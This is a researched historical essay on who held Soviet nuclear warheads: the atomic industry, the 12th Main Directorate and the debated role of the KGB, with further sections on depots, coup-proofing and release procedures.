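# Soviet custody of nuclear warheads: the 12th Main Directorate, the KGB, and what separate custody suggests for state AI systems

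## What does it mean to keep warheads apart from the forces that would fire them?

Split custody means that one organisation holds nuclear warheads and another holds the means of delivering them. The Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and at its peak owned tens of thousands of warheads, kept most of them this way. Specialist troops kept the warheads in guarded depots, while bomber regiments, missile brigades and artillery units had the aircraft, missiles and guns but no warheads in peacetime. The specialists and the combat units took their orders through different channels. Until 1958 the specialists worked for the atomic industry; after that they belonged to the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence.

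Pavel Podvig of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, a research group, describes two large exceptions to this separation in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Naval crews took charge of their weapons once these were aboard ship, and from the second half of the 1960s missiles in silos were kept with their warheads in place.

The warhead is the part that explodes. The delivery system carries it to the target, and may be a ballistic missile with its launcher, an aircraft, a submarine or a heavy gun. Aircraft bombs are not strictly warheads, but the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons uses "warhead" for both, and that usage suits the Soviet case too. Mating means fitting a warhead to its missile or loading a bomb on an aircraft. Arms-control specialists count a weapon as deployed only after mating. *Lock Them Up*, a 2017 proposal from UNIDIR,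 the United Nations' disarmament research institute, builds on that point. While warheads are in storage, a state needs extra time and a deliberate decision before it can use them.

In an invented example, a bomber regiment has twenty aircraft at an airfield, with crews, fuel and target maps. A depot in a forest forty kilometres away holds thirty nuclear bombs, with technicians, cranes and lorries. If the regiment's commander joined a plot and decided to bomb a city, the aircraft could take off within the hour, but they would have no nuclear bombs on board. If the plotter were the depot's commander instead, that officer would have thirty bombs but could move them only by lorry, and the lorries would have to get past guards who might know nothing of the plot.

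The depot's commander could still do harm alone, by sending a bomb to a nearby town in a lorry or by using the thirty he holds to bargain. But to carry out the strike that the weapons exist to deliver, he and the commander of the forces that would fire them each need what the other has. They would have to conspire, or one would have to seize the other's half by force, or somebody would have to forge the order that brings the halves together. In the early years even a theft might not have been enough, because the depots kept the first Soviet bombs as components that only specialised crews could assemble.

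### Five powers over one warhead

"Who controlled the warheads?" is too blunt a question, because at least five different powers over a warhead can lie in different hands.

Custody means physically possessing a warhead and being responsible for storing, accounting for and maintaining it. The US Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), a manual on weapon safety, defines custody a little more broadly, as responsibility for the control and movement of nuclear weapons and for access to them, and adds that it "may include accountability".

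Guards need weapons and a perimeter to keep intruders out. They do not need keys to the vault or knowledge of how to service the warheads, and they can belong to a different organisation from the one that has custody. Oleg Bukharin, a physicist who studied the Soviet nuclear complex, cites a 1947 decree signed by Stalin under which 1,400 state security troops protected the new warhead design centre at Sarov (Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*). The troops guarded the perimeter while scientists and engineers worked inside.

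Transport is easy to overlook because the custodian often does it. It should be treated as a separate stage because a warhead on a train or a lorry has left the vault and has not yet reached anyone who can use it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' short profile of the directorate, *12th Main Directorate*, the main risk of theft is during transport.

Release is the authorised handover of a warhead from its custodians to a delivery unit. The custodians carry it out, but the decision comes from outside the depot. Launch authority is the right to order the weapon's use, and it too can be divided. Podvig thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the command system would pass on a launch order only after a signal that enemy missiles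 were on their way. A first strike would have no such signal, so the supreme commander and the defence minister would both have had to order staff to generate one by hand.

While the Soviet division of powers was still new, the CIA (1963) reported that the operations directorate of the General Staff planned nuclear use; that the GAU, the army's artillery directorate, stored and maintained the warheads; that another body, most likely the KGB, handled security; and that warheads could go from storage to the units only on the authority of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Russian accounts contradict the part about storage, since by 1963 the 12th Main Directorate had been doing that job for about five years. The CIA's informant may have meant the army's own field depots or may have been wrong, so sources of this kind should be read with caution.

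How far a split restrains anyone depends on where the two chains of command meet. In the invented case, the officers at the airfield and the depot each have half of what they need, but a general who commands both has all of it. During the first decade of the Soviet arsenal, the industry had the bombs and the military had the bombers, so the chains met only at the top of the state. Podvig infers that a release would have taken a joint decision by the political and military leadership. After 1958 the chains met lower down, in the Ministry of Defence. Vladimir Verkhovtsev (2011), writing as head of the directorate in *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the Security of Nuclear Weapons"), listed the principles it has followed since its early years: restricted access, constant checking, strict secrecy, and a division of functions inside the military department. Such a division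 restrains colonels and generals but, taken alone, does little to restrain a defence minister.

Much the same happened in the United States. In July 1945, Los Alamos scientists gave the US Army the plutonium for the first test explosion in exchange for a receipt. According to a declassified official history published by the Nautilus Institute (2015), the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense then fought over custody for fourteen years. The American military won at the end of the 1950s, at about the same time as the Soviet military.

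In NATO, American custodial units hold the weapons and allied forces have the aircraft. Under the rules in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), the allied unit gets its order from NATO commanders and the custodians get theirs from American commanders. The custodians hand over a weapon only when a valid order has come through both channels. The manual calls this handover "transfer" and reserves "release" for permission to use the weapon, a distinction that confuses readers who move between American and Soviet material.

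### The Soviet institutions

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the Politburo, the small group of leaders who acted in the committee's name, made the important state decisions, and ministers carried them out. The party also oversaw appointments. At the nuclear plants, Bukharin writes, the Central Committee, the Council of Ministers (the government's cabinet) and the regional party organisations controlled the choice of personnel.

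The Ministry of Defence commanded the armed services. Within the ministry, the General Staff planned nuclear strikes, transmitted the orders for them, and gave units the codes for checking those orders in advance. The 12th Main Directorate was a separate branch of the same ministry.

The KGB, the state security service, answered to the party leadership, not the Ministry of Defence. It was both a foreign espionage service and a secret police, and it kept offices called special departments inside military units to look for spies and disloyalty. The name dates from 1954. Before that the service was the NKGB (1943–46), the MGB (1946–53) and, for a year, part of the MVD, the interior ministry. Many writers, Bukharin among them, use "KGB" for the whole period, which is convenient but can blur the differences between the service in 1950 and in 1970.

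The Soviet atomic industry began as a state security project in all but name. A Special Committee under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the NKVD (the interior commissariat), directed the work on the bomb. State security generals held key posts at the institutes and plants, and prisoners from the labour camps built many of them. The First Main Directorate, under the Council of Ministers, managed the work. In June 1953, a few months after Stalin's death, it became the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately dull name for the ministry that made nuclear warheads. The new leaders executed Beria and purged many state security officers, and the service's presence in the industry shrank. Verkhovtsev writes that the military units that accepted, stored and serviced warheads had formed inside the First Main Directorate. They stayed with the industry until 1958, when they and the central depots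 passed to the Ministry of Defence and became part of the 12th Main Directorate. Beria's control of the early project is one reason writers still disagree over whether the KGB ever held warheads.

### Coup-proofing

Rulers may also divide armed power because they fear their generals, which political scientists call coup-proofing. Erica De Bruin, in an interview with Hamilton College, defined a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by civilian or military elites to overthrow a sitting executive. Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* describes how rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria exploited special loyalties, built militaries parallel to the regular one, set up internal security agencies and paid them all properly. De Bruin studies one part of this, counterbalancing, which a review in The Strategy Bridge explains as keeping republican guards, secret police and similar forces outside the regular military.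 De Bruin told Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, that the evidence covers security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Counterbalancing does not seem to prevent coup attempts, according to *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* (2024), which cites De Bruin's work, but attempts succeed less often where rulers practise it. The main reason, according to Hamilton College's summary of De Bruin's findings, is that it gives some soldiers a motive to resist a coup. But it can also provoke one, because officers who see a rival force growing may strike first.

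Split custody resembles counterbalancing only when the custodian is outside the military. State security would qualify, and perhaps so would the atomic industry under Beria. A directorate of the Ministry of Defence would not, because the minister commands both the custodians and the forces that would fire the warheads. The comparison is also limited because the counterbalancing forces De Bruin describes matter for their ability to fight in the streets of a capital, and a nuclear warhead is a poor weapon for that.

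### The state of the record

For a long time outsiders had almost no information. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, recalled in an interview with the Nuclear Museum that he was dissatisfied early on with the available material, which consisted of official statements, opaque military writing without specifics, and information from the American government. The sources have improved since, though less than one might expect. Podvig calls documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent" and relies mostly on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews, but he thinks these are enough to be fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

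The fullest Russian source is *Рожденные атомной эрой* ("Born of the Atomic Era"), a history of the directorate published in 2007. It is the closest thing to an official account and has the faults of one. Podvig found no accidents involving non-strategic weapons in it, but allows that some may have gone unreported. Verkhovtsev's article gives a better idea of how far to trust the directorate on its own record. It claims that no accident in the history of the country's nuclear weapons ever involved a warhead. Podvig counts three nuclear-armed submarines lost at sea with 25 nuclear weapons, two armed missiles that exploded in their silos in 1967, and a missile that blew up during loading in Kamchatka in 1977 and threw its warhead into the water. Verkhovtsev might answer that none of those weapons was in a depot at the time, but the claim isn't limited to depots. Outside the official literature,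 *Soviet nuclear support troops ("mute" troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"*, an article on a Russian military history site, describes both competence and carelessness, as elsewhere in the Soviet army.

Memoirs and the interviews that researchers began gathering in the 1990s fill some of the gap. Besides ordinary forgetting, their weakness is that they come from so few people. The 2001 chapter on strategic forces includes a note that there is "almost no information" on the command system, and its description is based mainly on the American analyst Bruce Blair and on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet veteran of that system. Podvig's 2025 paper cites Yarynich again, along with the 2001 book. So even when three publications agree, their claims may come from only one or two witnesses.

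German scientists who had worked on the Soviet project and later went home supplied much of Western intelligence's early data. The National Security Archive (2018) has published secret CIA interviews from the mid-1950s with scientists and technicians from the Soviet bloc, including an eyewitness to a 1955 thermonuclear test. These people knew laboratories and test sites, but had little reason to know who signed for a warhead at a depot. Bukharin adds that effective KGB counterintelligence helped to push the United States towards technical collection, such as satellite photography. Satellite images can show a storage site's fences, bunkers and rail spur, but not whose order is needed to open it.

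Documents are scarce because the Soviet state limited who could see them and, in some cases, how many existed. Warhead plants and design centres stood in closed cities that appeared on no map. Code names for uranium differed from plant to plant and changed from time to time. Bukharin quotes a former chief engineer at the Mayak plutonium plant, who recalled that only the director knew the production plans and that staff prepared all the documents in single copies. Bill Moon, an American official who later worked with the directorate's officers on warhead security, told Scripps News that even inside Russia nobody was allowed to say the words "12th Main Directorate".

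## Who held Soviet warheads, and did the KGB ever have custody?

The atomic industry held the Soviet Union's nuclear warheads until 1958, and the Ministry of Defence held them after that. State security troops guarded the centre that designed the first warheads and perhaps some of the later depots, and state security officers watched the people who worked in both. The evidence that the KGB ever had custody is much weaker, and consists mainly of one sentence in an American book from 1974 and some remarks by a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. The idea also arose partly because Lavrenti Beria ran the early atomic project with policemen in senior posts.

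### Two ancestors

The 12th Main Directorate descends from two organisations, one in the military and one in the atomic industry. They operated separately for about ten years, during which only the industry held bombs.

The 12th Main Directorate began on 4 September 1947 as a "special department". English translators use the same phrase for the KGB's offices inside army units, but the two had different Russian names and different jobs. The directorate still counts 4 September as its birthday, and Verkhovtsev notes that a 2006 presidential decree made the date the professional holiday of Russia's nuclear support specialists.

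Accounts of the department's purpose vary. According to FAS, the Ministry of Defence set it up to study American nuclear weapons, their possible use and their effects. Verkhovtsev places it in the General Staff, as does an album that the directorate published for its fiftieth anniversary. According to the album, the department's task was to direct atomic tests. Yuri Zavalishin (2007), a former director of the Avangard warhead plant at Sarov, reprints the album's chronology in *Создание промышленности ядерных боеприпасов* ("The Creation of the Nuclear Munitions Industry"). The difference in purpose may be small, because in 1947 the Soviet Union had nothing to test, and officers preparing for a test could do little except study American tests.

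The album dates the changes that followed. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet explosion, the General Staff turned the department into its 6th Directorate, and in November the directorate moved under the war ministry. In February 1952 the ministry enlarged the directorate's staff so that it could run tests, study the weapons' effects in combat and train specialists. In March 1957 the directorate took over from military intelligence the service that listened for foreign nuclear explosions, but it had still not held any bombs.

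The bombs belonged to the atomic industry's First Main Directorate. According to the album, it set up a department in March 1951 to store and account for "special products" and finished weapons. The album lists no earlier storage body. In May the directorate added one department to accept weapons from the plants and another to build "special objects". According to figures Zavalishin prints, the Soviet Union had only eleven warheads in 1950, so they probably stayed close to the Sarov plant that made them. The dates fit a secret American intelligence estimate of May 1965, *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, which counted about six storage sites created between 1951 and 1955 and about 24 by the end of 1958.

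When Stalin died in March 1953, the Soviet army was still some months away from receiving its first atomic weapons, according to Smirnov and Zubok in *Nuclear Weapons after Stalin's Death*. So for three and a half years the industry held all the bombs, and in practice it was not storing them for the armed forces. The air force was the first service to receive weapons, in the form of bombs for its long-range aircraft. Zavalishin dates the first warheads for missile units to 1955 and the first nuclear torpedoes to 1957. Through those years the depots came under a section of the new Ministry of Medium Machine Building called the Main Directorate of Instrument-Building, and then under its successor, the Main Directorate of *komplektatsiya* (roughly, "kitting-out").

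This custody was not purely civilian, because the storage units were military. The warhead plants also had military assembly brigades. Zavalishin's list of their first commanders includes artillerymen, a tank officer and a bomber navigator, several of them veterans of the war against Germany. The brigades mostly fired test rounds from each batch, but they also supplied the officer who ran storage and transport at the plant. These people wore uniform but took their orders from a civilian ministry. When the military finally took over the depots, many of its own officers returned to its command.

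### The handover of 1958

According to the album, the industry transferred its kitting directorate to the Ministry of Defence on 23 November 1957. On 9 January 1958 the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers used it to create a Main Directorate of Special Armament within the ministry. On 29 April this was renamed the Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence.

Verkhovtsev gives two dates for the transfer of the depots. One passage says the ministry had received them by the beginning of 1958, along with the warheads inside, the equipment, the inspectors posted at the plants, and the training centres for assembly crews. A few pages later, the book says the central depots passed to the military in August 1958. Both could be right if the paperwork went through in the winter and the military took over the sites during the following months, in which case the change of custody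 took most of a year.

The 6th Directorate, the older military predecessor, also joined the new body. The album dates this to 14 February 1957, eleven months before the new body existed, so the year is presumably a misprint for 1958 or 1959. The merger explains why the directorate celebrates 1947 as its founding year, which it took from the 6th Directorate, although that predecessor had never held a bomb. Its list of chiefs also shows General Viktor Bolyatko in charge from 1947 to 1965, as if it had been one organisation throughout.

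A different account circulates in English. According to FAS, the First Main Directorate and the ministry's special department merged after the 1949 test into a main directorate for "testing, stockpiling, and operating nuclear weapons". General Yevgeny Maslin, who headed the directorate in the mid-1990s, used the same words in a 1995 article, so FAS is probably repeating a version of his account. Maslin, however, wrote that the new body absorbed only parts of the First Main Directorate. Both versions put the bombs in military hands nine years too early, and Maslin seems to have combined two separate events. The First Main Directorate ran the atomic industry until 1953, and both Verkhovtsev, a later head of Maslin's directorate, and Podvig say the industry kept the warheads until 1958.

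### Inside the Rocket Forces

In December 1959 the Soviet leadership created a new armed service, the Strategic Rocket Forces, to run its long-range missiles. According to a Russian reference book that Podvig edited in 1998, the Main Directorate joined the new service in 1959 and left in 1974, when the ministry re-created it as a separate body.

The album doesn't mention this, but two of its entries would make sense for an organisation that had just left one of the armed services. General Yefim Boichuk replaced General Nikolai Yegorov as head in 1974, and in 1975 the directorate's formations became special troops of the Supreme High Command's reserve. Podvig's 2025 paper mentions only "various reorganizations", through which the directorate remained a distinct branch.

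A 1964 letter offers weak evidence the other way. N. Saichuk's *Soviet nuclear support troops ("mute" troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"* quotes the letter, from General Kramar, chief of staff of the Kyiv Military District. Kramar wrote that the district did not correspond with the units of the 12th Main Directorate, had no accurate data on their real names or locations, and listed them only under cover names as formations of "Central Subordination". The letter does not mention the Rocket Forces. They also took their orders from Moscow, so a district headquarters would have known just as little about the depots under either arrangement.

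The album gives no number for the Main Directorate of April 1958, and historians have wondered whether it became the "12th" only in 1974. If the quotation is exact, the letter shows that Kramar was already using the number in 1964.

The custodians' fifteen years in the Rocket Forces complicate the idea that split custody provides restraint. If the 1998 account is right, the commander of the Rocket Forces commanded both the warheads' custodians and the missile crews from 1959 to 1974, at least for land-based strategic missiles. The two chains of command would then have met one level below the defence minister. The air force, the navy and the ground forces still had to go to another service for their warheads, so for them the split was, if anything, sharper.

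### The services' own depots

The 12th Main Directorate never held every warhead on land. It ran the big central depots, which most sources call Object S, including some beside the warhead plants in the Urals. Below these depots were the technical bases, which belonged to the armed services and stored warheads closer to the forces that would use them.

Each service had its own 6th Directorate to look after this second layer. It received warheads from the central depots and oversaw their safety, security and accounting while the service had them. The bases came under the service's armaments directorate. In 1993, Sergei Rogov and Alexander Konovalov of Moscow's Institute of USA and Canada Studies described this arrangement as a double line of authority, in which the 12th Main Directorate supervised the bases but the services commanded them administratively.

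The sources also conflict on the origin of these 6th Directorates. According to the 1998 reference book, the ministry's 6th Main Directorate grew out of the 12th and was responsible for planning nuclear strikes. The ministry abolished it in the late 1950s and divided its functions among the services. According to the album, the 6th Directorate dates from 1949, worked on tests and training, and later became part of the 12th Main Directorate. The album's sequence is more plausible because the ministry had no main directorate for nuclear weapons before 1958 from which a 6th could have grown. The services may still have taken the number from the ministry's old nuclear office, and perhaps some of its staff.

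The services had real control over their bases. In 1976 the military council of the 28th Army in Belarus dismissed the commander of the army's mobile technical base after a poor inspection, even though he had patrons in Moscow. Saichuk, who reports the dismissal, counts 38 nuclear support sites of all kinds in Soviet Ukraine, ranging from some of the most modern in the country to what soldiers called "nuclear cellars". At one cellar, an army's head of rocket and artillery services found warheads in sealed barrels and learned that the staff put out open containers of water when the air got too dry.

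Russia ended the two-layer system only after the Soviet Union dissolved. In June 1998, General Eugene Habiger, then head of US Strategic Command, told reporters that the 12th Main Directorate had taken over the navy's nuclear weapons on 1 April and the air force's on 1 May, so that everyone would follow the same safety and security rules. He said the Rocket Forces' weapons might follow by the end of the year.

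After 1958, the Ministry of Defence held Soviet warheads, through a specialist directorate at the centre and the armed services nearer the front. The KGB had no obvious place at either level.

### Barron's sentence

John Barron, a *Reader's Digest* journalist, made the contrary claim most plainly in *KGB: The Secret Work of Soviet Secret Agents* (1974). He wrote that the KGB "even retained custody of nuclear warheads" until the late 1960s, and lost them when the military persuaded the leadership that atomic weapons would be impractical in a future internal struggle. Barron names no document, unit or witness in that sentence. Western analysts were still quoting it at the end of the 1990s.

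The idea that the KGB held the warheads is appealing because it would be a clear case of coup-proofing. Party leaders who feared their generals would have had good reason to leave the bombs with the secret police.

If Barron was right, the KGB would have needed technicians, assembly crews, training schools and a department to run them, and a decree in the later 1960s would have transferred all this to the military. No such body or decree appears in the Russian chronologies. For the years when Barron's handover should have taken place, the only change in the album is that a service for monitoring nuclear explosions joined the directorate in 1966. In Podvig's account, custody passed directly from the industry to the 12th Main Directorate.

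These accounts are not independent, however. Podvig cites the directorate's own history for the organisation, Zavalishin's chronology is the directorate's album, and Verkhovtsev used to run the directorate. Soldiers writing the history of their own service have little reason to dwell on years when policemen did the job instead, and Verkhovtsev's claim that no warhead was ever in an accident is another reason to doubt that the directorate's accounts are complete. Evidence from people outside the directorate is needed to judge whether the KGB ever had custody, and the answer differs by period.

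### Beria and the first bombs

The years from 1945 to 1953 are the best ones for the KGB theory, and they also show where it goes wrong.

Stalin's decree of 20 August 1945, reproduced in Zavalishin, created Beria's Special Committee and, under it, the First Main Directorate. Boris Vannikov, the commissar for munitions, headed the directorate. His first deputy was Avraami Zavenyagin, who had been one of Beria's deputies at the NKVD. Another deputy, the state security general Pavel Meshik, supervised the directorate's security section, a former NKVD unit that had overseen gas mask production. Bukharin quotes Yuli Khariton, who designed the first Soviet bomb, as recalling that "Beria's people were everywhere".

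Police officials oversaw the custodians of the first Soviet bombs, and police guarded the perimeter at Sarov. But the bombs belonged to the First Main Directorate, and in the same decree Stalin forbade any organisation or person to interfere in its work, or even ask for information about it, without special permission. At least on paper, that kept out the state security ministry as well as the army. State security did own part of the project but lost it early. According to Bukharin, in 1944 the NKVD founded the institute that developed plutonium processing, but the institute moved to the wider programme in October 1945.

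Most of the confusion starts with Beria's own position. He gave up the NKVD around the end of 1945 and from then on ran the atomic project as a senior member of the government. In 1947 the Council of Ministers ordered Viktor Abakumov, the minister of state security, to step up his service's work against spies and saboteurs at Sarov. The order would have been odd if state security were already running the site. So while the first bombs were accumulating, Beria was responsible for them and someone else ran the secret police.

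The one exception came after Stalin's death in March 1953, when Beria took back the merged police and security ministry and kept the atomic project. For about sixteen weeks he commanded the custodians, the guards and the counterintelligence officers, and the army had not yet received its first atomic weapon. In the spring of 1953, then, the head of Soviet state security did have the country's nuclear weapons. The colleagues who arrested Beria on 26 June may have had this in mind. On the same day they turned the First Main Directorate into an ordinary ministry.

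Even when Beria oversaw both the security police and the atomic industry, the industry had custody of the warheads and the police did not run the depots. So when he lost power, the warheads stayed where they were.

State security lost a good deal of influence over the next few years. A court condemned Meshik together with Beria, and both were shot in December 1953. Bukharin writes that the industry came to look like any other branch of military production. But Zavenyagin, an NKVD veteran, kept a senior post and became minister in 1955, so he was in charge of the ministry that held the depots when the industry set up its kitting directorate in March of that year. The KGB still had duties concerning people and information. It vetted staff, and plant directors had to consult it before they let workers leave the closed cities on holiday. Its Department K, based in Moscow with regional branches,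 protected nuclear secrets.

Barron's word "retained" implies that the KGB had the warheads from early on and kept them. But between 1953 and 1958 the KGB was losing influence in the only organisation that had any warheads.

### The colonel's evidence

The theory that the KGB had custody of warheads after 1958 rests mostly on Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who passed secrets to the Americans and the British in 1961 and 1962. He told them that warheads were kept in special depots, away from the launchers. He said the depots belonged to the GAU, the army's artillery directorate, under General N. N. Zhdanov, and that elite KGB troops guarded them.

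The same account appears in the CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, the report that described control as divided among the General Staff, the GAU, the KGB and the Central Committee. The report does not name its informant, but he was almost certainly Penkovsky, so Penkovsky and the report do not count as two independent sources for KGB guards. The report names Zhdanov, gives the guard troops the same unusual title, and covers events up to mid-1961, just after Penkovsky's first long meetings with Western officers. It also bears the marking CHICKADEE, which the agency used for what Penkovsky told it in person.

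According to the report, the KGB provided the guards, controlled security at the depots, and carried warheads to the units in specially equipped railway carriages. A general in the GAU coordinated the security of the storage sites with the KGB, which would have been pointless if the KGB had run them. The Central Committee's permission to issue a warhead went through the defence minister to the missile commander, and the KGB had no say in it. So the main source for a KGB role in these years contradicts Barron on custody.

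Penkovsky could also have been wrong about the rest. The CIA circulated the report as unevaluated information, and according to a note in it, the source could not locate storage areas or warhead plants. Penkovsky had trained as an artilleryman, and his best contacts were among the generals of the army's missile and artillery troops. One would expect to hear from them that the artillery directorate held the warheads, because a service's technical bases came under its armaments directorate, although the central depots did not.

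The guards are harder to identify. Penkovsky called them OMSDON, short for "independent special-purpose motorised rifle division". The well-known formation with that title was the Dzerzhinsky Division near Moscow, which belonged to the interior ministry's troops for most of the post-war period. Outsiders, and even Soviet officers, did not always distinguish between types of security troops, so "KGB" may mean the interior ministry here.

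Some other evidence makes state security guards plausible. They had protected Sarov since the 1940s, and in 1992 a general of the 12th Main Directorate said that some of its storehouses stood on factory grounds, where the plant's guards would have controlled at least the outer fence. Saichuk's full list of units and facilities at one central depot, the 332nd Object S near Makarov in Ukraine, is evidence against this. The depot had its own "separate battalion of electrified barriers and guards" for a perimeter of 17 kilometres, and its own railway base with 32 special carriages, so it did not need the KGB to guard or move warheads. The KGB appears on the list as having an office in the depot's town, alongside the interior ministry's office, the field bank and the shops. However, the list is undated and includes a 1960s model of locomotive, so it does not establish who guarded the depot in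 1961. Responsibility for guarding warheads may have passed from one service to another at some point, but nobody has published the date.

The American estimate of 1965 is stronger evidence on custody than any of this, because its compilers had Penkovsky's material and other sources. They put the army's nuclear weapons in Ministry of Defence depots, often a long way from the units, and thought that authority to release them probably lay with the ministry. They described a similar system for the air force and the Rocket Forces, except that the ministry's storage sites were inside the air base or launch complex. They were writing in the middle of the period when, according to Barron, the KGB held all the warheads. They hedged and could have been mistaken, but they had no reason to protect the 12th Main Directorate's reputation, and their account of who held the warheads agrees with the directorate's.

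### Watching, and the power to refuse

Much of what looks like KGB control in other Western reports was surveillance. Another report that the CIA (1963) circulated describes troops at missile launch sites living in isolation under strict KGB supervision, at places whose exact coordinates only a few people in the General Staff knew. This describes well how the KGB treated soldiers with secrets, but it does not establish who had the warheads.

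The KGB's special departments inside the armed forces handled security clearances, according to FAS's *Special Departments in the Armed Forces*. They could presumably keep an officer out of a depot by refusing clearance, which gave the KGB power over individual custodians. If Penkovsky was right about the railway carriages, the KGB also came closer to controlling the weapons themselves, because its escorts could have stopped a release by refusing to move, even without a formal right to veto it. No source describes an escort doing this.

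There is one recorded case of a KGB special department objecting. During the 1976 inspection in Belarus, the army's commander, General Armenopolov, brought people into the warhead store without agreeing the list with the head of the special department, then ordered six warheads sent to a missile brigade. The KGB officer called this an abuse of authority and threatened to report it. Armenopolov stationed the army's signals chief beside the console, with orders to let nobody contact Moscow or the district, and carried on. The KGB officer had no key to withhold. The transport caused the delay, because most of the vehicles had flat tyres and none left the park for fourteen hours.

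## How did a warhead get from storage to a missile or an aircraft?

For an army missile, custodians took the warhead out of its bunker on an order from the General Staff, drove it in a guarded convoy to a meeting point, fitted it to the missile and handed the missile over to its crew. A warhead still in a central depot first had to travel by rail. Aircraft bombs had a shorter trip because the bunker was usually on or near the airfield. The process took hours at best and could take most of a day. Soviet planners could accept this delay as long as they expected a long crisis before any nuclear war.

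### From the factory to the front

Warheads started at the assembly plants, which briefly stored some of them just after assembly and just before dismantling. The 12th Main Directorate collected new warheads for its central depots, which were spread from the Kola Peninsula in the north-west to the Far East. From there, warheads went to the services' regional technical bases in the rear, then to front-line technical bases near the units that would fire the weapons.

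According to the 1965 American estimate, the Soviet Union had about 24 storage sites at the end of 1958, after which construction sped up rapidly and the older sites grew as well. *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity* (1999), by the Princeton researcher Joshua Handler, gives the best public count for later years, drawing on declassified satellite photographs, official statements and the Russian press. Handler counts 29 central sites in the Soviet Union, of which about twenty were large depots with several bunkers and the rest were smaller and more specialised. Builders started a thirtieth in the Far East in the mid-1980s but never finished it.

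The central depots were a small part of the network. John Deutch, then director of central intelligence, told the US Senate in 1996 that there had been over 500 nuclear storage sites in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in 1990. A year earlier, a CIA official had given a figure of over 600 for the Soviet Union alone in 1989. The larger figure covers a smaller area, so the two were probably counting different things. Polnar (2024), in *Soviet nuclear munitions in Czechoslovakia*, mentions about two hundred special facilities in the Soviet Union without explaining what counts as one. Whichever figure is right, most storage sites must have belonged to the armed services rather than the 12th Main Directorate.

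The central depots were much larger, though. In satellite photographs from around 1970, a typical one had four to eight bunkers inside a fenced area of four to nine square kilometres. By comparison, CIA analysts in 1963 measured a regional base near Berdichev, in Ukraine, at about 1,500 metres by 500, with two cross-shaped storage buildings. Handler estimates that a central depot could hold 240 to 400 warheads, based on a 1998 Russian newspaper report. The newspaper said that a site had about a dozen structures, each with six to eight storage facilities, and that each facility held 40 to 50 warheads. Taken literally, that is a minimum of nearly 3,000 warheads per site, and twenty such sites would probably have had room for more than the Soviet Union ever owned. Handler assumes that the reporter meant six to eight bunkers in all.

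Not every warhead on land fitted this scheme. Moysey Rabinovich, an émigré whose 1993 paper Handler cites, wrote that the army's missile and artillery directorate, the successor to the GAU, kept nuclear warheads at fifteen arsenals of its own. He wrote that one building at Bronnaya Gora in Belarus held 216, divided equally among three types of short-range missile. If the other arsenals held as many, as Rabinovich believed, the artillery directorate had more than 3,000 warheads until 1979, when the 12th Main Directorate took them over. A site map that the Soviet Union supplied under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows a separate area where the building should be, so the building probably existed, but the numbers depend on Rabinovich alone. If he was right, Penkovsky may have been describing real depots when he said that the artillery directorate held warheads, and assuming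 that there were no others.

### Makarov-1

Saichuk's inventory of the 332nd Object S, west of Kyiv, also known as Makarov-1, shows what a central depot consisted of.

| Makarov-1 | Figures from Saichuk |
|---|---|
| Area | 1,800 hectares: 1,150 for the technical zone, 650 for housing and administration |
| Perimeter | 17 km of guarded fence |
| Bunkers | Four, partly buried, with about 5,000 square metres of usable space |
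| Reserves | Own water, power and life support for 60 days |
| Railway | 11 km of track, two locomotives, 32 special carriages, two laboratory carriages |
| Road vehicles | 263 |
| Military staff | Over 100 officers, about 60 warrant officers, about 700 conscripts |
| Civilian staff | 430 |
| Closed town | 3,200 residents, 937 of them children |

The depot stored bombs for aircraft and warheads for intercontinental, medium-range and anti-aircraft missiles and for the ground forces' missiles. Its bunkers could withstand a blast of about twenty atmospheres, while a third of one atmosphere is enough to wreck most houses.

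Much of the inventory is transport. Of the 263 vehicles, 172 belonged to what Saichuk calls the combatant group, which presumably would have gone out with the warheads. With these and its own trains, the depot could send warheads any distance without borrowing transport from the military district. The 341st Object S, near Kirovograd, had 22 wheelsets for the European track gauge, so its carriages could continue into Bulgaria, Romania and Hungary.

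Makarov-1 seems to have been fairly typical. When General Habiger visited another central depot, near Saratov, in June 1998, he found 3,500 people living there, 1,200 of them military. The bunker his hosts opened was built into a hillside and had five storage bays. In 1996 a deputy head of the 12th Main Directorate said its depots had an average of 11 kilometres of railway each, the same as Makarov-1. Handler reports both.

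Warheads had to keep moving between these places even in peacetime, and many more would have had to move in a war. The Odessa Military District was to form a front (a group of armies) that could use up to 600 nuclear weapons in its first operation. By Handler's estimate, about two central depots would hold that many. Saichuk writes that the district had fewer on its territory, so the custodians constantly practised bringing more from arsenals in the interior.

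### Releasing a warhead for an army missile

In peacetime the custodians could issue a warhead only on a written order from the Chief of the General Staff. In 1975 custodians at one base refused a spoken order from him. Podvig, drawing on the command-system veteran Valery Yarynich, describes orders sent down the normal chain of command by cable or radio, with authorisation codes that the receiving unit checked against those it already held. The written-order rule probably applied only in peacetime, and the coded orders were probably for war, when nobody could wait for a courier, although neither Saichuk nor Podvig says so.

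The code check, which came early in the process, guarded against forged orders. The weapons had no blocking devices until much later, so after the handover nothing inside the warhead would have stopped a missile crew from using it.

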